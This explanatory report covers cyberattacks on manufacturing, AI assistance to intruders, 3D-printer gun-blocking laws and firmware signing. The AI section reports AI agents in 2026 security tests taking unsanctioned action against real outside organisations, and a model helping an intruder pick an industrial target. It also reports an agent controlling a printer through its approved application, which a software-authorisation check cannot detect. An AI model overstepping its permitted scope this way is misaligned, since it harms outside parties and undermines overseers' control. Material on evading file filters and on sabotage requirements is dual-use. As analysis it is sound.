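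Belikovetsky and colleagues describe this as the first complete attack of its type, from the initial break-in to the destruction of a device that used the part. The demonstration shows that every step can work, but not how often the attack would succeed against a company that tests its parts, because the researchers played both attacker and victim. They knew what the part was for and could test their changes before the flight. A drone propeller is also a convenient target, since it spins fast, carries a heavy load for its size and fails visibly.

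Later work has concentrated on detection. Belikovetsky and others found that comparing a printer's sound with a recording of a good print can reveal when the new print differs. This method checks what the machine did, so it could catch a change made after the design file passed inspection. Roscoe and colleagues developed a tool that finds flaws in mesh files before printing starts.

Many current printers take jobs through a phone app and the manufacturer's servers, whereas the printer in the experiment took them from a nearby computer. This shifts some of the risk from the owner's computer to the manufacturer's servers. In August 2023 a fault in Bambu Lab's online service resent old jobs to customers' printers, and some started printing while their owners slept. This was an accident, not an attack, but it showed that a single service could start many machines at once. The small number of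 leading printer makers helps regulators, but it would also help an intruder who broke into one company's systems.

### An industrial robot under attack

Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues examined the standard design of industrial robot controllers in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), which they called the first systematic study of its kind. They worked out what an attacker could gain and tested attacks on a real ABB robot arm. By interfering with the controller, they could make the arm move slightly off its programmed path while it appeared to work normally.

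*Breaking the Laws of Robotics* (2017), a conference talk on the research, compared a robot's basic requirements to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws. A robot should sense and move accurately, refuse commands that would damage it, and never harm people. The researchers reported that a remote attacker could violate all three requirements by combining several flaws, and could also steal industrial secrets. They did not injure anyone in their tests, so their evidence on harm to people is that the attacker could defeat the protections against it.

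The researchers also searched the public internet and found 28 industrial robots that outsiders could reach directly. Factories were using about two million robots at the time, so most intruders would have to get into the factory's network first. *Rogue Robots*, a longer account for industry, praises ABB for welcoming the findings and starting work on changes to its current products.

Newer controllers generally offer better protection, such as individual log-ins and encrypted connections, but factories replace robots slowly, so many of the robots in use in 2017 probably still are. A follow-up paper, *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory*, explains that such machines often accept whatever other devices on their network send them, because their designers never expected outsiders on the network. An owner can put a firewall around an old robot, but the robot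 will still accept commands from anyone who gets through.

### What a secret defect would require

A saboteur who wants a product to fail later needs to know what the part does, because weakening a shelf bracket or a decorative cover would do little or no harm. A contract manufacturer may not know a part's purpose, so someone who broke into its computers might not learn it either. The customer's network would be a better source, since the engineers there keep drawings of the whole product and calculations of the loads on each part.

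The defect also has to get past the factory's checks. A workshop that only measures parts with calipers would miss an internal weakness, but an aerospace supplier might find it by X-raying parts or pulling samples apart in a test machine. If a saboteur altered the file for a batch of 500 parts and the factory tested five to destruction, all five would be weak, so one adequate test would expose the problem in the whole batch. Cheap consumer goods get less testing, but their failures usually do less harm.

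Stuxnet shows how much work it can take to keep sabotage secret. It counts as damage to a plant because it wore out equipment and left the uranium unchanged. Even so, its developers had to know how the centrifuges behaved, how the operators monitored them and how far the machines could be pushed before anyone became suspicious.

There is no publicly confirmed case of hackers making a manufacturer's products secretly defective. That absence is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because investigators might blame such a failure on bad material or a careless worker. At the Polish heating plant, a sudden shutdown was mistaken for a contractor's error, and a propeller that broke a year after leaving the factory would be much harder to trace to an attack. The more obvious explanation for the lack of cases is that saboteurs usually want attention or immediate disruption, and shutting down a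 plant achieves both with far less effort.

### What a new product would require

For an intruder, making a factory produce something new would be the closest equivalent to buying a machine. The intruder would need a plant with suitable equipment, the right material already loaded and enough time to make the product unnoticed. Most machine shops also need a person to clamp the workpiece and unload it afterward.

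Time is also a problem for intruders who want to make a part. Stopping a turbine takes moments, but many prints take more than two hours. On the day of the attack on the smaller Polish heating plant, the intruders were active for nearly five hours, and staff had started repairs after about two. Someone making a part would try to avoid attention, and the same intruders had explored the network for a week without setting off a response. But a machine that runs when it should be idle uses up material and leaves an object behind, which staff could notice.

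Someone then has to collect that object. An employee could do it, but an employee who can enter the building and use the machine would have little need for a hacker. The intruder might instead add a false order to a contract manufacturer's system and let the staff make and post the part. This would also bypass any check on new customers, but it would still leave an unpaid order and a delivery address. At present, most contract manufacturers would accept a paying customer's order for an ordinary-looking part, so hijacking would become attractive mainly if strict checks on buyers were introduced.

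Highly automated factories would be easier to take over. Some print farms already use 3D printers that push finished parts off the bed and start the next job, and a robot cell can load and unload a mill overnight. An AI system that controlled everything in such a building, including the robots that assemble and move the parts, might not need to ship anything. No known case comes close to this. Seizing production on a large scale would be even harder, since a factory's suppliers, customers and staff would notice if it stopped making what they expected.

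### Whether AI lowers the expertise required

The most sophisticated attacks required people who could break into computers, people who understood industrial controllers and people who knew the physical process. AI already helps with computer intrusion. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations, including a water utility in Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* finds that the intruder showed no real knowledge of industrial systems and had not set out to attack any. Claude identified one server as a gateway to the utility's control systems and rated it a valuable target.

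Claude then tried to guess the server's password and failed. Dragos saw no sign that the intruder reached the control systems. It concludes that the models added no new techniques for attacking industrial equipment, but made it easier for ordinary intruders to find. The models also cut the time needed to write tools from days or weeks to hours.

CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote part of the file-destroying program used against the manufacturer in the Polish attacks. The code contained nonsensical comments, and a shortcut apparently meant to save time made the program considerably slower.

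Both cases involved models that are now about a year old, and newer ones do much better in tests. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a report that Claude could help hackers develop strategies against controllers used by water utilities. The consulting firm Booz Allen gave AI agents eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory with real industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agents met every objective, in one case getting from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. They also moved physical equipment, a step the Mexican intruder never reached. However, a laboratory has no operators on shift to notice a pump behaving oddly, and moving equipment is easier than making it produce something useful.

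The security company Frenos tested planning alone, giving 10 models information about industrial targets and asking for complete attack plans in 2,520 attempts. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded only 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. The best open-weight model, which people can run without any company's permission, succeeded 36.2% of the time. If each attempt were independent, three tries with that model would produce at least one workable plan about 74% of the time, but a novice might not be able to tell which plan was workable.

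Frenos did not name the models, and it sells protection against the attacks it describes. It may have underestimated what the models can do because its test set-up was simple. The test had no comparison group of people working without AI, so it does not measure uplift. No one carried out the plans on a working plant.

AI agents may also attack without being asked. During security tests in 2026, some entered or targeted real outside systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* records that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

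Expertise was already a weak barrier to simple damage, as Tureby's password shows. AI could still increase the number of attacks, because an agent can look for badly protected equipment around the clock. AI could make a bigger difference to secret defects, because it might be able to read a company's drawings and identify the parts that matter. Changing an existing design is easier than creating one from a photograph, so AI models' low scores on new CAD parts give only limited reassurance. The saboteur would still need to test the altered part or trust a simulation.

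AI helps least with switching a plant to a new product, because the remaining obstacles are mostly physical. Manual loading and clamping is now one of the main protections against hijacking, and factories will remove it as they automate those steps to save labour.

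## Screening files before a machine will run them

A check on each file would apply to whoever sends the job, even an intruder using someone else's machine, unless the sender had disabled the check. New York and California passed laws in 2026 that could put such checks into new 3D printers. Both laws rely on a detection algorithm, the part of blocking technology that checks whether a file would produce a prohibited object.

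### Comparing files, shapes and commands

The simplest detection algorithm looks for exact copies. It runs a file through a hash function, which reduces the file to a short string of characters, and checks whether that string is on a list made from known gun files. This is fast and almost never produces a false match, but any change to the file changes the string. Weinberg (2026), who used to oversee trust and safety at a large 3D printing service, points out that a small alteration with no effect on how a part works would stop its file from matching the list. Users can also change the string unintentionally by exporting the same design again with a finer triangle mesh.

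Comparing shapes avoids this problem. The software measures features such as dimensions, holes and curves, and looks for similar models in a library. It could still recognise the bracket after someone had turned it on its side or exported the file again. Someone has to set how close a match must be, and a looser setting flags more altered copies but also more harmless objects.

People in the industry disagree about whether this technology is ready. *‘It’s not going to work’* (Lieb, 2026) quotes a manager at Physna, an Ohio geometric search company, who calls the technology "mature" and ready for this use. Weinberg wrote in February 2026 that no software could work out whether a file was a gun part or a hinge. Both could be right, because finding similar shapes is easier than working out what a shape is for.

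3D Printing Journal's *Six levels of 3D printer security against 3D-printed guns* describes a more ambitious algorithm, in which the slicer would estimate an object's strength from its material, wall thickness and layer direction, and block any object that could withstand the loads on a gun part. Simulating those loads would make every job slower to prepare, and the slicer would also block harmless parts that happen to be strong enough.

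Some jobs reach the printer only as G-code, which is harder to interpret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gives the example of a simple rectangular part whose G-code ran to 173,490 lines. *Needle in a Haystack* (2021) explains that design information is lost when software converts a CAD model to a mesh, and again when a slicer converts the mesh to G-code. A detection algorithm can still plot the nozzle's path to get a picture of the object. An image classifier, a program trained on labelled pictures, then sorts that picture into a category such as "pistol" or "cup".

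### On the printer, in the slicer or on a server

A check inside the printer would cover every job, including those loaded from a memory card. But cheap printers have little memory or processing power, and EFF argues that many could not turn G-code back into a model and compare it with a database. Weinberg adds that a chip capable of the analysis would change the economics of printer design. This objection should weaken as chips improve, though a manufacturer that sells a printer for $199 can afford few extra parts.

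The slicer usually runs on an ordinary computer, which has plenty of power to screen files, but users can choose a different slicer. To prevent that, the manufacturer would have to make its printers reject G-code from any other program. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Firearms* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, a June draft of the state's bill listed this design as an option, along with a check in the firmware and any equally secure method compatible with open-source software.

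A remote server could run heavier analysis, and its operator could update the library for everyone at once. But every design would leave the owner's building, and a printer without an internet connection could not start a job. Weinberg notes that desktop printers do not have a connection by default. Many popular models already receive jobs through the manufacturer's servers, though, so their owners would notice less change.

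### Published accuracy tests

Few researchers have published tests of gun detection for 3D printers. *C3PO* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018) converted the G-code of 22 models into 62,200 pictures in 10 classes, including pistols, gun parts, toy guns, cups and horses. Its classifier put 92.1% of the test pictures in the right class with one view of the object, and 93.6% with three.

These results are poor evidence of how well the classifier would recognize unfamiliar designs. The researchers pictured each of the 22 models from many angles and then split the pictures randomly between training and testing, so the classifier had almost certainly seen every test object before from another angle. All mistakes also count equally toward the accuracy figure. Confusing a pistol with a revolver lowers it as much as confusing a pistol with a cup, although a printer should block both guns.

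Li and colleagues also simulated cameras watching the object as it prints, for cases where the system cannot read the G-code. The best version was right 78.4% of the time. It needed about 350 layers on average to decide, and a typical object in the set had about 500, so the printer would already have made most of the object.

In *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing*, many of the same researchers (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018) reported a higher accuracy of 98.16% on 61,340 smaller pictures from 30 models. But they had first removed by hand the pictures they could not recognise. A detection algorithm in a real printer would have to classify those too.

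Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models*, studied AI systems that turn a photograph into a printable model. They collected 114 pictures of weapons, weapon parts, realistic replicas and tools for theft or fraud, then altered them to make 1,057 variants. They also tested ways to stop the systems from producing such shapes, including a filter on the finished geometry, which is the closest equivalent to a check before printing.

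The geometry filters had F1 scores of 0.7 to 0.8. An F1 score combines the share of harmful shapes that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect filter scores 1. The filters had particular trouble with harmless objects that resemble harmful ones. When the researchers combined several safeguards, including checks on the original picture, less than 1% of the harmful geometry got through, but the system also rejected 11% of harmless cases. The benchmark deliberately includes difficult look-alikes, so the error rate on ordinary prints should be lower. No one has published that rate, which is the figure a printer owner most needs.

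### Why shape does not reveal purpose

Many gun parts resemble parts of other machines. Weinberg observes that engineering software can calculate where a spring will wear out but cannot tell whether it is for a door, a shock absorber or a catapult. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026), an article on a 3D printing news site, asks how software could distinguish a gun barrel from a tube. Even a perfect measurement of an object's shape would not always show whether it is a gun part.

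An object that looks like a gun can still be hard to label. Both of the 2018 datasets class a prop Beretta as a pistol, so a detection algorithm trained on them would be following its labels correctly if it blocked a film studio from printing the prop. The right label also depends on the printed material, and EFF notes that the proposed laws would apply even to printers that work in chocolate.

Much of the information that reveals what a part is for is outside the file. A person who knew what else the customer had printed, and which parts they had bought, could often guess the purpose of an ambiguous tube. A detection algorithm given only the file has to treat everyone who makes that tube the same way.

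Some gun parts are more distinctive than these examples suggest. A conversion device has to fit a particular factory-made pistol, and a printed frame that uses factory-made parts must have holes and slots in the right places. A designer can freely change the outside of such a part, but not so easily the places where it meets other components. Shape comparison should work best on these parts, and is much less promising for screening every metal tube or spring.

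### The false-alarm problem

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when prohibited files are very rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter checks 300 million print jobs a year and that one in a million would produce a prohibited object. If the filter detects 95% of those 300 prohibited jobs, it stops 285. If it also wrongly stops 0.1% of lawful jobs, that adds about 300,000 false alarms, so only about one stop in 1,050 is correct.

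A stricter definition of a match changes the result considerably. The other rates in this table are also invented.

| How the filter matches | Prohibited jobs detected | Lawful jobs wrongly stopped | Correct stops | Prohibited jobs missed | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad resemblance to gun parts | 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 285 | 15 | About 300,000 |
| Close resemblance to known parts | 80% | 1 in 100,000 | 240 | 60 | About 3,000 |
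| Copies and near-copies of known files | 50% | 1 in 10 million | 150 | 150 | About 30 |

Five in six of the jobs that the narrowest filter stops are prohibited, but it lets half of all prohibited jobs through. The middle filter catches most prohibited jobs and causes 1% as many false stops as the broad one. A regulator that cared about both kinds of error would probably choose a filter near the narrow end, because the broad filter catches 45 more prohibited jobs than the middle one but causes almost 300,000 more false stops.

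The results also depend on how common prohibited jobs are, which no one knows. If one job in 10,000 were prohibited, the broad filter would correctly stop 28,500 jobs and wrongly stop about 300,000. The calculation also counts jobs rather than guns. Making one gun may take several jobs, so stopping a single part could be enough to prevent it. But someone whose job is blocked can change the file and try again.

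Reviewing the mistakes might take only about 13 full-time staff. If a person could settle each of 300,000 disputed stops a year in five minutes, the work would take 25,000 hours. But the reviewers would have to look at customers' designs, and customers would have to wait for an answer. Neither state's law sets up a way to appeal.

### New York's mandate

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on May 27, 2026. The main section, as given in the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), defines a 3D printer broadly to include any machine that can make an object from a digital design file by additive manufacturing, or alter an object by subtractive manufacturing. A six-tonne five-axis mill would therefore need blocking technology, as would a $199 printer.

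The prohibited objects are firearms, their major components, unfinished frames and receivers (the parts that hold a gun's mechanism), and conversion devices. The state may build a library of gun files, including scans of guns police seized, and share it with manufacturers and software developers.

State agencies had 90 days to convene a working group of experts in fields such as additive manufacturing, AI and firearms regulation. The group must recommend minimum standards within a year of convening. The state then has nine months to issue rules, and a ban on selling printers without blocking technology starts a year later. If the 90 days ran from the governor's signature and everyone uses all the time allowed, the group should have convened by August 25, 2026, and the ban would begin in late May 2029. In *New York's New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility*, Stevenson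 also expects no effect until perhaps 2029. Only the final year is fixed, so faster work on the earlier steps could in principle bring the ban forward to December 2027.

There appears to be no public record that the working group has met. That does not prove it has missed its deadline, because the law does not require the group to work in public, as EFF complained in July.

The group can also stop the process by finding that requiring blocking technology is not technologically feasible. The state then does not have to issue rules until the group changes its mind. In EFF's view, independent experts can therefore at best pause the mandate until some company persuades the group that its product works. The law does not say how accurate a detection algorithm must be to count as feasible. With the invented rates above, a group could call either the broad or the narrow filter a success, depending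 on which errors it considered worse.

The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) contains the sales ban. The ban applies to anyone who sells or delivers a machine in the state, except for sales to licensed gunsmiths that the attorney general has approved. It does not exempt second-hand machines, so owners could keep an old printer but apparently could not lawfully sell it in New York. The attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful sales, and members of the gun industry face a penalty of $5,000 per machine.

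### California's mandate

California's governor signed AB 2047 on September 26, 2026. Earlier drafts set fixed dates, including a sales ban from December 2029. In the final version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the timing depends on ASTM International, an independent organisation that publishes technical standards for industry. California's Department of Justice must check every quarter, starting by July 1, 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. The standard must also show that the technology is feasible.

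If both conditions are met, the department has 24 months to publish its own requirements, and the sales ban begins a year after publication. If ASTM has published nothing by July 1, 2029, the department no longer has to check, though the law does not expressly forbid it from acting on a later standard.

The start of the ban therefore depends mainly on ASTM. The Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Firearms* (2026), another analysis for legislators, cites information that ASTM would publish its standard only a few months before September 2028. On that schedule, the ban could start around mid-2029 if the department published its requirements immediately, or in mid-2031 if it took the full 24 months. If ASTM published just before the July 2029 cut-off, the ban could be delayed until July 2032.

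It is unclear how far ASTM has got with a standard. The committee's analysis cites information implying that ASTM plans to write one, but does not give the source. Morales (2026), in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, describes the standard as still unwritten in October. Fabbaloo's *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision* doubts that ASTM is interested. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, predicts that ASTM will never issue a standard, arguing that reliable detection is impossible. That prediction is too confident, because a standard could set modest requirements that existing software can probably meet, such as recognising close copies of known files.

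California's law covers fewer machines than New York's. According to the committee, the state already defines a 3D printer as a device that builds objects from layers of "a resin or similar material", which excludes CNC mills. The law clearly covers industrial plastic printers, because the final amendments removed an exemption for printers sold only to aerospace, medical, car and engineering companies. Its coverage of metal printers is less clear, because a court would have to decide whether metal powder is similar to resin. The law exempts printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry, and the department may add other exceptions.

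| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | 3D printers |
| Prohibited objects | Firearms, major components, unfinished frames and receivers, conversion devices | Firearms and conversion devices |
| Who judges feasibility | A state working group | The Department of Justice, using an ASTM standard |
| If blocking is not feasible | No rules until the group decides otherwise | No ban, and the duty to check ends in July 2029 |
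| Likely start of the sales ban | May 2029 if officials use all their time | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 if ASTM publishes in 2028 |

The final text also dropped the most useful technical detail in the drafts. The June version would have required the department to set acceptable rates for both missed guns and false alarms, and it stated that no algorithm had to catch everything. The department can still set such rates, but the final law doesn't require it to.

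Farrar expects that two such large states could push manufacturers to change their printers for every market. A group of American prosecutors is seeking a nationwide change sooner. Its letter, quoted in Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge*, asks the companies to put blocking technology in all printers they sell in the United States.

### The case for stopping casual makers

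Supporters of technology that blocks gun printing want to stop the guns from being made, because police usually discover a printed gun only after it is finished. The California Police Chiefs Association made this argument. Everytown, which sponsored the California bill, told the Senate Judiciary Committee about several recent cases. In one, police found a San Jose teenager with 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers in his bedroom. In another, they found a printer still running in a closet at a home, along with 35 conversion devices.

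Many people who print guns presumably download a popular file and print it unchanged, because they lack the skill to design one. A narrow filter would block their first attempt. Some would look for a way around it, but a curious 15-year-old might give up, particularly if the refusal made clear that the print was illegal. Many would-be kit buyers in California seem to have given up too.

No one has tested whether blocking a print has the same effect as the rules on kits. Getting another file takes a few minutes, whereas a customer who could no longer buy a kit had to find a new supplier or learn a new skill. Blocking prints would also do little to stop sellers who supply hundreds of people, since they have a financial reason to find a workaround. Others could then copy it, as EFF argues. Blocking would help most before altered files became easy to find, and a state could lengthen that period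 by keeping its library up to date.

The Association of 3D Printing backs both states' laws, but its executive chairman told Lieb that "it's not going to work" and called the effort mostly a political statement.

### Privacy, trade secrets and censorship

EFF mainly objects that screening would inspect every lawful print job. A printer might send the design for a person's prosthetic part or protest sign to a company's server, and New York's law doesn't prohibit this. EFF also expects screening to expand beyond guns. Once printers can refuse gun files, a company could demand that they refuse copies of its spare parts, and a government could add symbols it disliked. Another EFF article gives the example of the whistles that people use to warn others about immigration raids.

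Running the check on the printer or the owner's computer would answer part of this objection, because the design would not need to be sent anywhere. A manufacturer could send the machine an updated library of gun designs, much as antivirus software updates itself, but would have to keep people from extracting gun files from it. Storing only measurements of each shape would reduce that risk. Either state could require checks to work this way, though detection would be weaker on cheap printers.

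The risk that screening will expand to other objects is harder to dismiss. Both laws cover only firearms and related parts, so a legislature would have to pass another law to extend the mandate. But adding a shape to a working system costs far less than building the system, and a manufacturer could add shapes for commercial reasons without a new law.

Businesses worry more about their designs. Fabbaloo argues that sending print files to an outside service would expose companies' intellectual property. A supplier making parts for an unreleased product could breach its contract by doing so. Several aerospace companies opposed the California bill, as did printer sellers and repair groups. New York's law also covers mills, so it could affect work that is far more confidential than household printing. Exempting factories would address this, but would also let someone with access to a factory make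 prohibited parts there.

Schneier (2026), in *3D Printer Surveillance*, accepts the aim of reducing gun violence but compares file screening to digital rights management (DRM), the software locks that companies put on films and music. Both try to stop a general-purpose computer from doing one thing. DRM never stopped determined copiers, but it probably discouraged some casual copying, so the comparison also partly supports screening.

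Supporters of screening sometimes cite office printers, many of which refuse to copy banknotes. Weinberg attributes that success to a concentrated industry that keeps its products closed, while desktop 3D printing grew out of open-source projects whose users expect to modify their machines. The 3D printing industry has since become more concentrated, but gun parts remain a very different target from banknotes. A gun part only has to work, whereas a forged banknote has to look like a real one, including any patterns that central banks add for software to recognise.

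Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* quotes a critic who objects that no one requires table saws or lathes to scan their work. The comparison to manual tools is weaker than it seems, because a table saw cannot turn a downloaded file into a finished part. New York's law would also require computer-controlled lathes to scan their work, which the critic considers absurd.

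### Gun-rights objections

The California Rifle & Pistol Association told legislators that criminals would alter files or buy printers in other states, while law-abiding hobbyists would pay more for theirs. The National Rifle Association describes homemade guns as an American tradition and argues that only responsible people would obey the restriction. The California association's argument is right about committed criminals, but it applies less well to teenagers, who may already own a printer and have no criminal contacts.

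Both groups also rely on the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. Since a 2022 Supreme Court decision, governments have had to show that a gun law fits the country's historical tradition of regulation. In an analysis for the Senate Judiciary Committee, the California legislature's own staff saw little danger to the state's law because it regulates the sale of machines rather than guns. They also noted that printing a gun without a manufacturer's licence is already illegal in the state. No court has yet ruled on a printer mandate.

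The free-speech question is less settled, because requiring a manufacturer to install particular software might count as compelled speech. In 2026, a federal appeals court held that computer code gets constitutional protection only when it expresses something, which would help a state defend a requirement to install software designed to control a machine. The committee's analysis still describes the law as uncertain.

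### Designs that no list contains

A list of known file hashes cannot catch a new AI-generated design, because the new file's hash is not on the list. Shape comparison might catch the design if it resembles a known gun closely enough. Such a resemblance is fairly likely when someone asks an AI model to adapt a published design, or when the new part has to fit a factory-made pistol. It is less likely when the AI starts from a description of what the object should do.

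Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on how much a list would miss. They searched three popular design websites for 83 objects from their collection and found something broadly similar for about 86% of them, but a precise match for only 42%. A state library would cover guns better than these websites did, because it would include files from specialist gun sites. The collection also contained keys and card-skimming parts, which are rarely worth sharing because they often have to fit one particular lock or machine.

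The AI systems reproduced many of these shapes well. When they worked from clear pictures, their average scores for preserving the harmful form ranged from 3.12 to 3.66 on a five-point scale, and most of the errors were in fine details. The researchers printed a knuckleduster from one of the results, and it passed a strength test. In tests of commercial services, only three requests (0.28%) triggered a warning. A company that generates a model could check it before sending the customer a file, but these services hardly do so at present.

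A photograph shows only the outside of an object, so the experiment is weaker evidence about guns with working internal mechanisms. AI models' low scores on accurate CAD parts also weaken the case for applying its result to those guns. A designer who asked for help on a forum would give the state a chance to add the file to its library, but if the designer used only a chatbot, the state might not learn of the design until police seized the weapon.

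AI could also help with screening. A developer could generate thousands of variations on each known part in the library and train a detection algorithm to recognise them, which would make small alterations less effective at evading detection. These variations would not include devices that work on a different principle.

Both laws define the task as detecting any file that would produce a firearm, including new designs, which goes beyond matching. Roscoe and colleagues nevertheless expect the California approach to mean comparing models with known threats, which is what available software can do. Even an algorithm that met the full legal definition would detect only guns and gun parts. An AI-designed weapon of another kind would pass the check, and a legislature would have to recognise the danger before it could require manufacturers to block it.

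## Firmware signing and machines that lock themselves

Firmware controls what a 3D printer does with a job, so anyone who can install different firmware can remove a file check. Firmware signing is the main way to prevent this. Manufacturers adopted it largely to protect customers from tampering, but it can also enforce restrictions that customers do not want.

### How a signature works

The manufacturer runs the finished firmware through a hash function, the same kind of tool used to find exact copies of gun files. A common one, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit hash. The manufacturer then uses a private key, which is a secret number, to compute a signature from the hash, and sends out the firmware and signature together.

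The machine holds a matching public key, which does not need to be secret. At start-up, it hashes the firmware and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches that hash. If the check fails, the machine does not run the firmware.

A toy version of RSA, a standard signature method, shows why the public key can check signatures but not create them. Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 55 and 3, the private key is 27, and the firmware's hash is 8. The manufacturer raises 8 to the power of 27, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 2, as the signature. The machine cubes 2 and gets 8, which matches the hash. If someone alters the firmware so that its hash is 9, cubing the signature still gives 8, so the check fails.

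Anyone could work out the private key in this example, because 55 is easy to factor into 5 and 11. Bambu Lab's *Security White Paper* (2025) lists RSA with 2,048-bit keys, where the number in place of 55 has about 617 digits. That is far too large for an ordinary computer to factor by standard methods.

### Secure boot, attestation and signed jobs

Secure boot repeats this test for each layer of software as the machine starts. A small program fixed permanently in the chip at the factory checks the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Bambu Lab reports that all its printers have secure boot. The chip in each printer stores a hash of the company's public key in fuses that no one can rewrite, so an attacker cannot substitute another key. The X and H series also check whether anyone has changed the system files.

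Remote attestation lets a distant computer find out which software a machine started with. A chip in the machine records a hash of each program as it loads. The distant computer sends a random number, which the chip signs together with the recorded hashes. The distant computer then compares the hashes with an approved list. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. A regulator could use this to confirm that a printer still had its file check.

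Bambu Lab uses "attestation" in a more limited sense. Each printer has its own certificate, which it can use to prove to the company's servers that it is a genuine Bambu Lab machine. The certificate does not show what software the printer is running.

A manufacturer could also require signatures on job files. A screening service would sign each file it cleared, and the printer would run only signed files. Because the screening would happen elsewhere, even a cheap printer could rely on analysis that takes a lot of computing power, and its owner could transfer the cleared file on a memory card. But the owner would need the service's approval for every job, even for a harmless part such as a replacement shelf bracket.

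| Check | What a pass proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware signature | Someone with the private key approved this exact code | That the code is safe or includes a file check |
| Secure boot | The machine started with approved code | That no one has exploited a flaw in the code since |
| Remote attestation | A particular machine started with the software it reports | What the machine is making |
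| Signed job file | Someone with the key approved this exact file | That the object is harmless |

Signing can keep a screening check in place, but it does not make the check more accurate. If a detection algorithm mistakes a gun part for a hinge, the screening service will still give the file a valid signature.

### Bambu Lab's authorisation update

In January 2025, Bambu Lab announced firmware that would carry out important commands only when authorised software sent them. Bambu Lab's *Firmware Update Introducing New Authorization Control System* (2025) lists starting a print over a network, moving the axes, setting temperatures and upgrading the firmware among these commands. The company released a test version for its X1 printers first and said that all future models would have the system.

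Bambu Lab's reasons were that an intruder who controlled a printer's heaters and motors could do serious damage, and that its servers had been receiving up to 30 million unauthorised requests a day. Under the new system, the printer checks a signature on each important command. The company's own slicer can produce these signatures, but other slicers would have to pass their jobs to a new program, Bambu Connect.

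The update resembled blocking technology only in letting the manufacturer decide which software could control the printer over a network. It did not check designs, and owners could still start any print from a memory card without authorisation. However, a manufacturer could later add a file check to the permitted software.

Many customers and competitors objected. Josef Prusa, who runs the rival manufacturer Prusa Research, called the industry's direction "quite scary", according to 3D Printing Industry. Owners of print farms worried that they would lose reliable access to their machines. Bambu Lab's *Updates and Third-Party Integration with Bambu Connect* denies that the company would disable printers remotely or monitor everything people print. It also announces an optional Developer Mode, which leaves the printer's local connections open to other software. Owners who choose this mode are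 responsible for their own network security and get no customer support for the mode.

Within days, people had extracted the private key from Bambu Connect. The key authorised commands but could not sign firmware, so Hackaday's *Bambu Lab Tries to Clarify Its New Beta Authentication Scheme* (2025) was too sweeping in concluding that there was "absolutely no point" to the company's changes. Bambu Lab keeps its firmware-signing keys inside the company. The keys in its desktop software are much harder to keep secret because every customer receives them, and the company later acknowledged that they have no hardware protection.

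Restricting a machine to approved software also does little to stop an AI agent that uses the approved program. The University of Georgia's agent ran its circuit-board printer through the on-screen controls of the printer's own application, so a check on which program sent the commands could not have distinguished the agent from a person.

The dispute resumed in 2026. Aftermath reports that the developers of OrcaSlicer, a popular independent slicer, had refused to support Bambu Connect. Another developer, Paweł Jarczak, published a modified OrcaSlicer that could use Bambu Lab's online service directly, and the company demanded that he remove it. Bambu Lab's *Setting the record straight on Cloud Access and Community* argues that an open-source licence lets people change the company's code but does not entitle them to use its servers. It also alleges that the modified program impersonated the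 official one. Geerling replies in *Bambu Lab is abusing the open source social contract* that the program used Bambu Lab's published code verbatim.

Software Freedom Conservancy's *Comprehensive Response to Bambu's AGPLv3 Violations* (2026) takes Jarczak's side. The group, which defends open-source licences, accuses Bambu Lab of violating the AGPLv3 by keeping its networking software secret and trying to impose further restrictions on Jarczak. The group has begun writing a replacement for that software. Bambu Lab later said it regretted that its message "came across as a legal threat", according to Tom's Hardware's *Open source non-profit claims Bambu Lab violated license*.

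Bambu Lab has a reasonable interest in protecting its servers. But when remote printing depends on those servers, the company can also influence which software its customers use. A law requiring blocking technology would strengthen its position, because the company could cite the law as a reason to refuse access to independent programs.

### Machine tools that lock after a move

Some expensive machine tools lock when a sensor detects that they have been moved. The controller then will not run the machine until the builder supplies a code. Before supplying it, the builder can ask where the machine is and who now owns it.

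Public accounts of these locks are scarce. *High precision machines cannot move without the permission of the manufacturer* (2017), an anonymous blog post, retells a discussion on a machinists' forum. One member's company had bought eight Mori mills and moved them to another plant, where they would not work. Other members said some other Japanese machines, including Citizen's, had the same kind of lock. This evidence is second-hand, but at least one major builder, DMG Mori, confirms the practice. In a statement about its dealings with Russia, it says it is fitting more of its machines with devices that prevent use after an unauthorised move.

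A relocation lock suits a large mill far better than a desktop printer, because a machine that weighs several tonnes rarely moves and its owner usually deals with the builder anyway. The lock needs no internet connection and no access to the owner's designs. However, it does not prevent misuse at the original address, and an honest company could lose days of production while it waits for an unlock code. A second-hand buyer could also own a machine that the builder declines to unlock.

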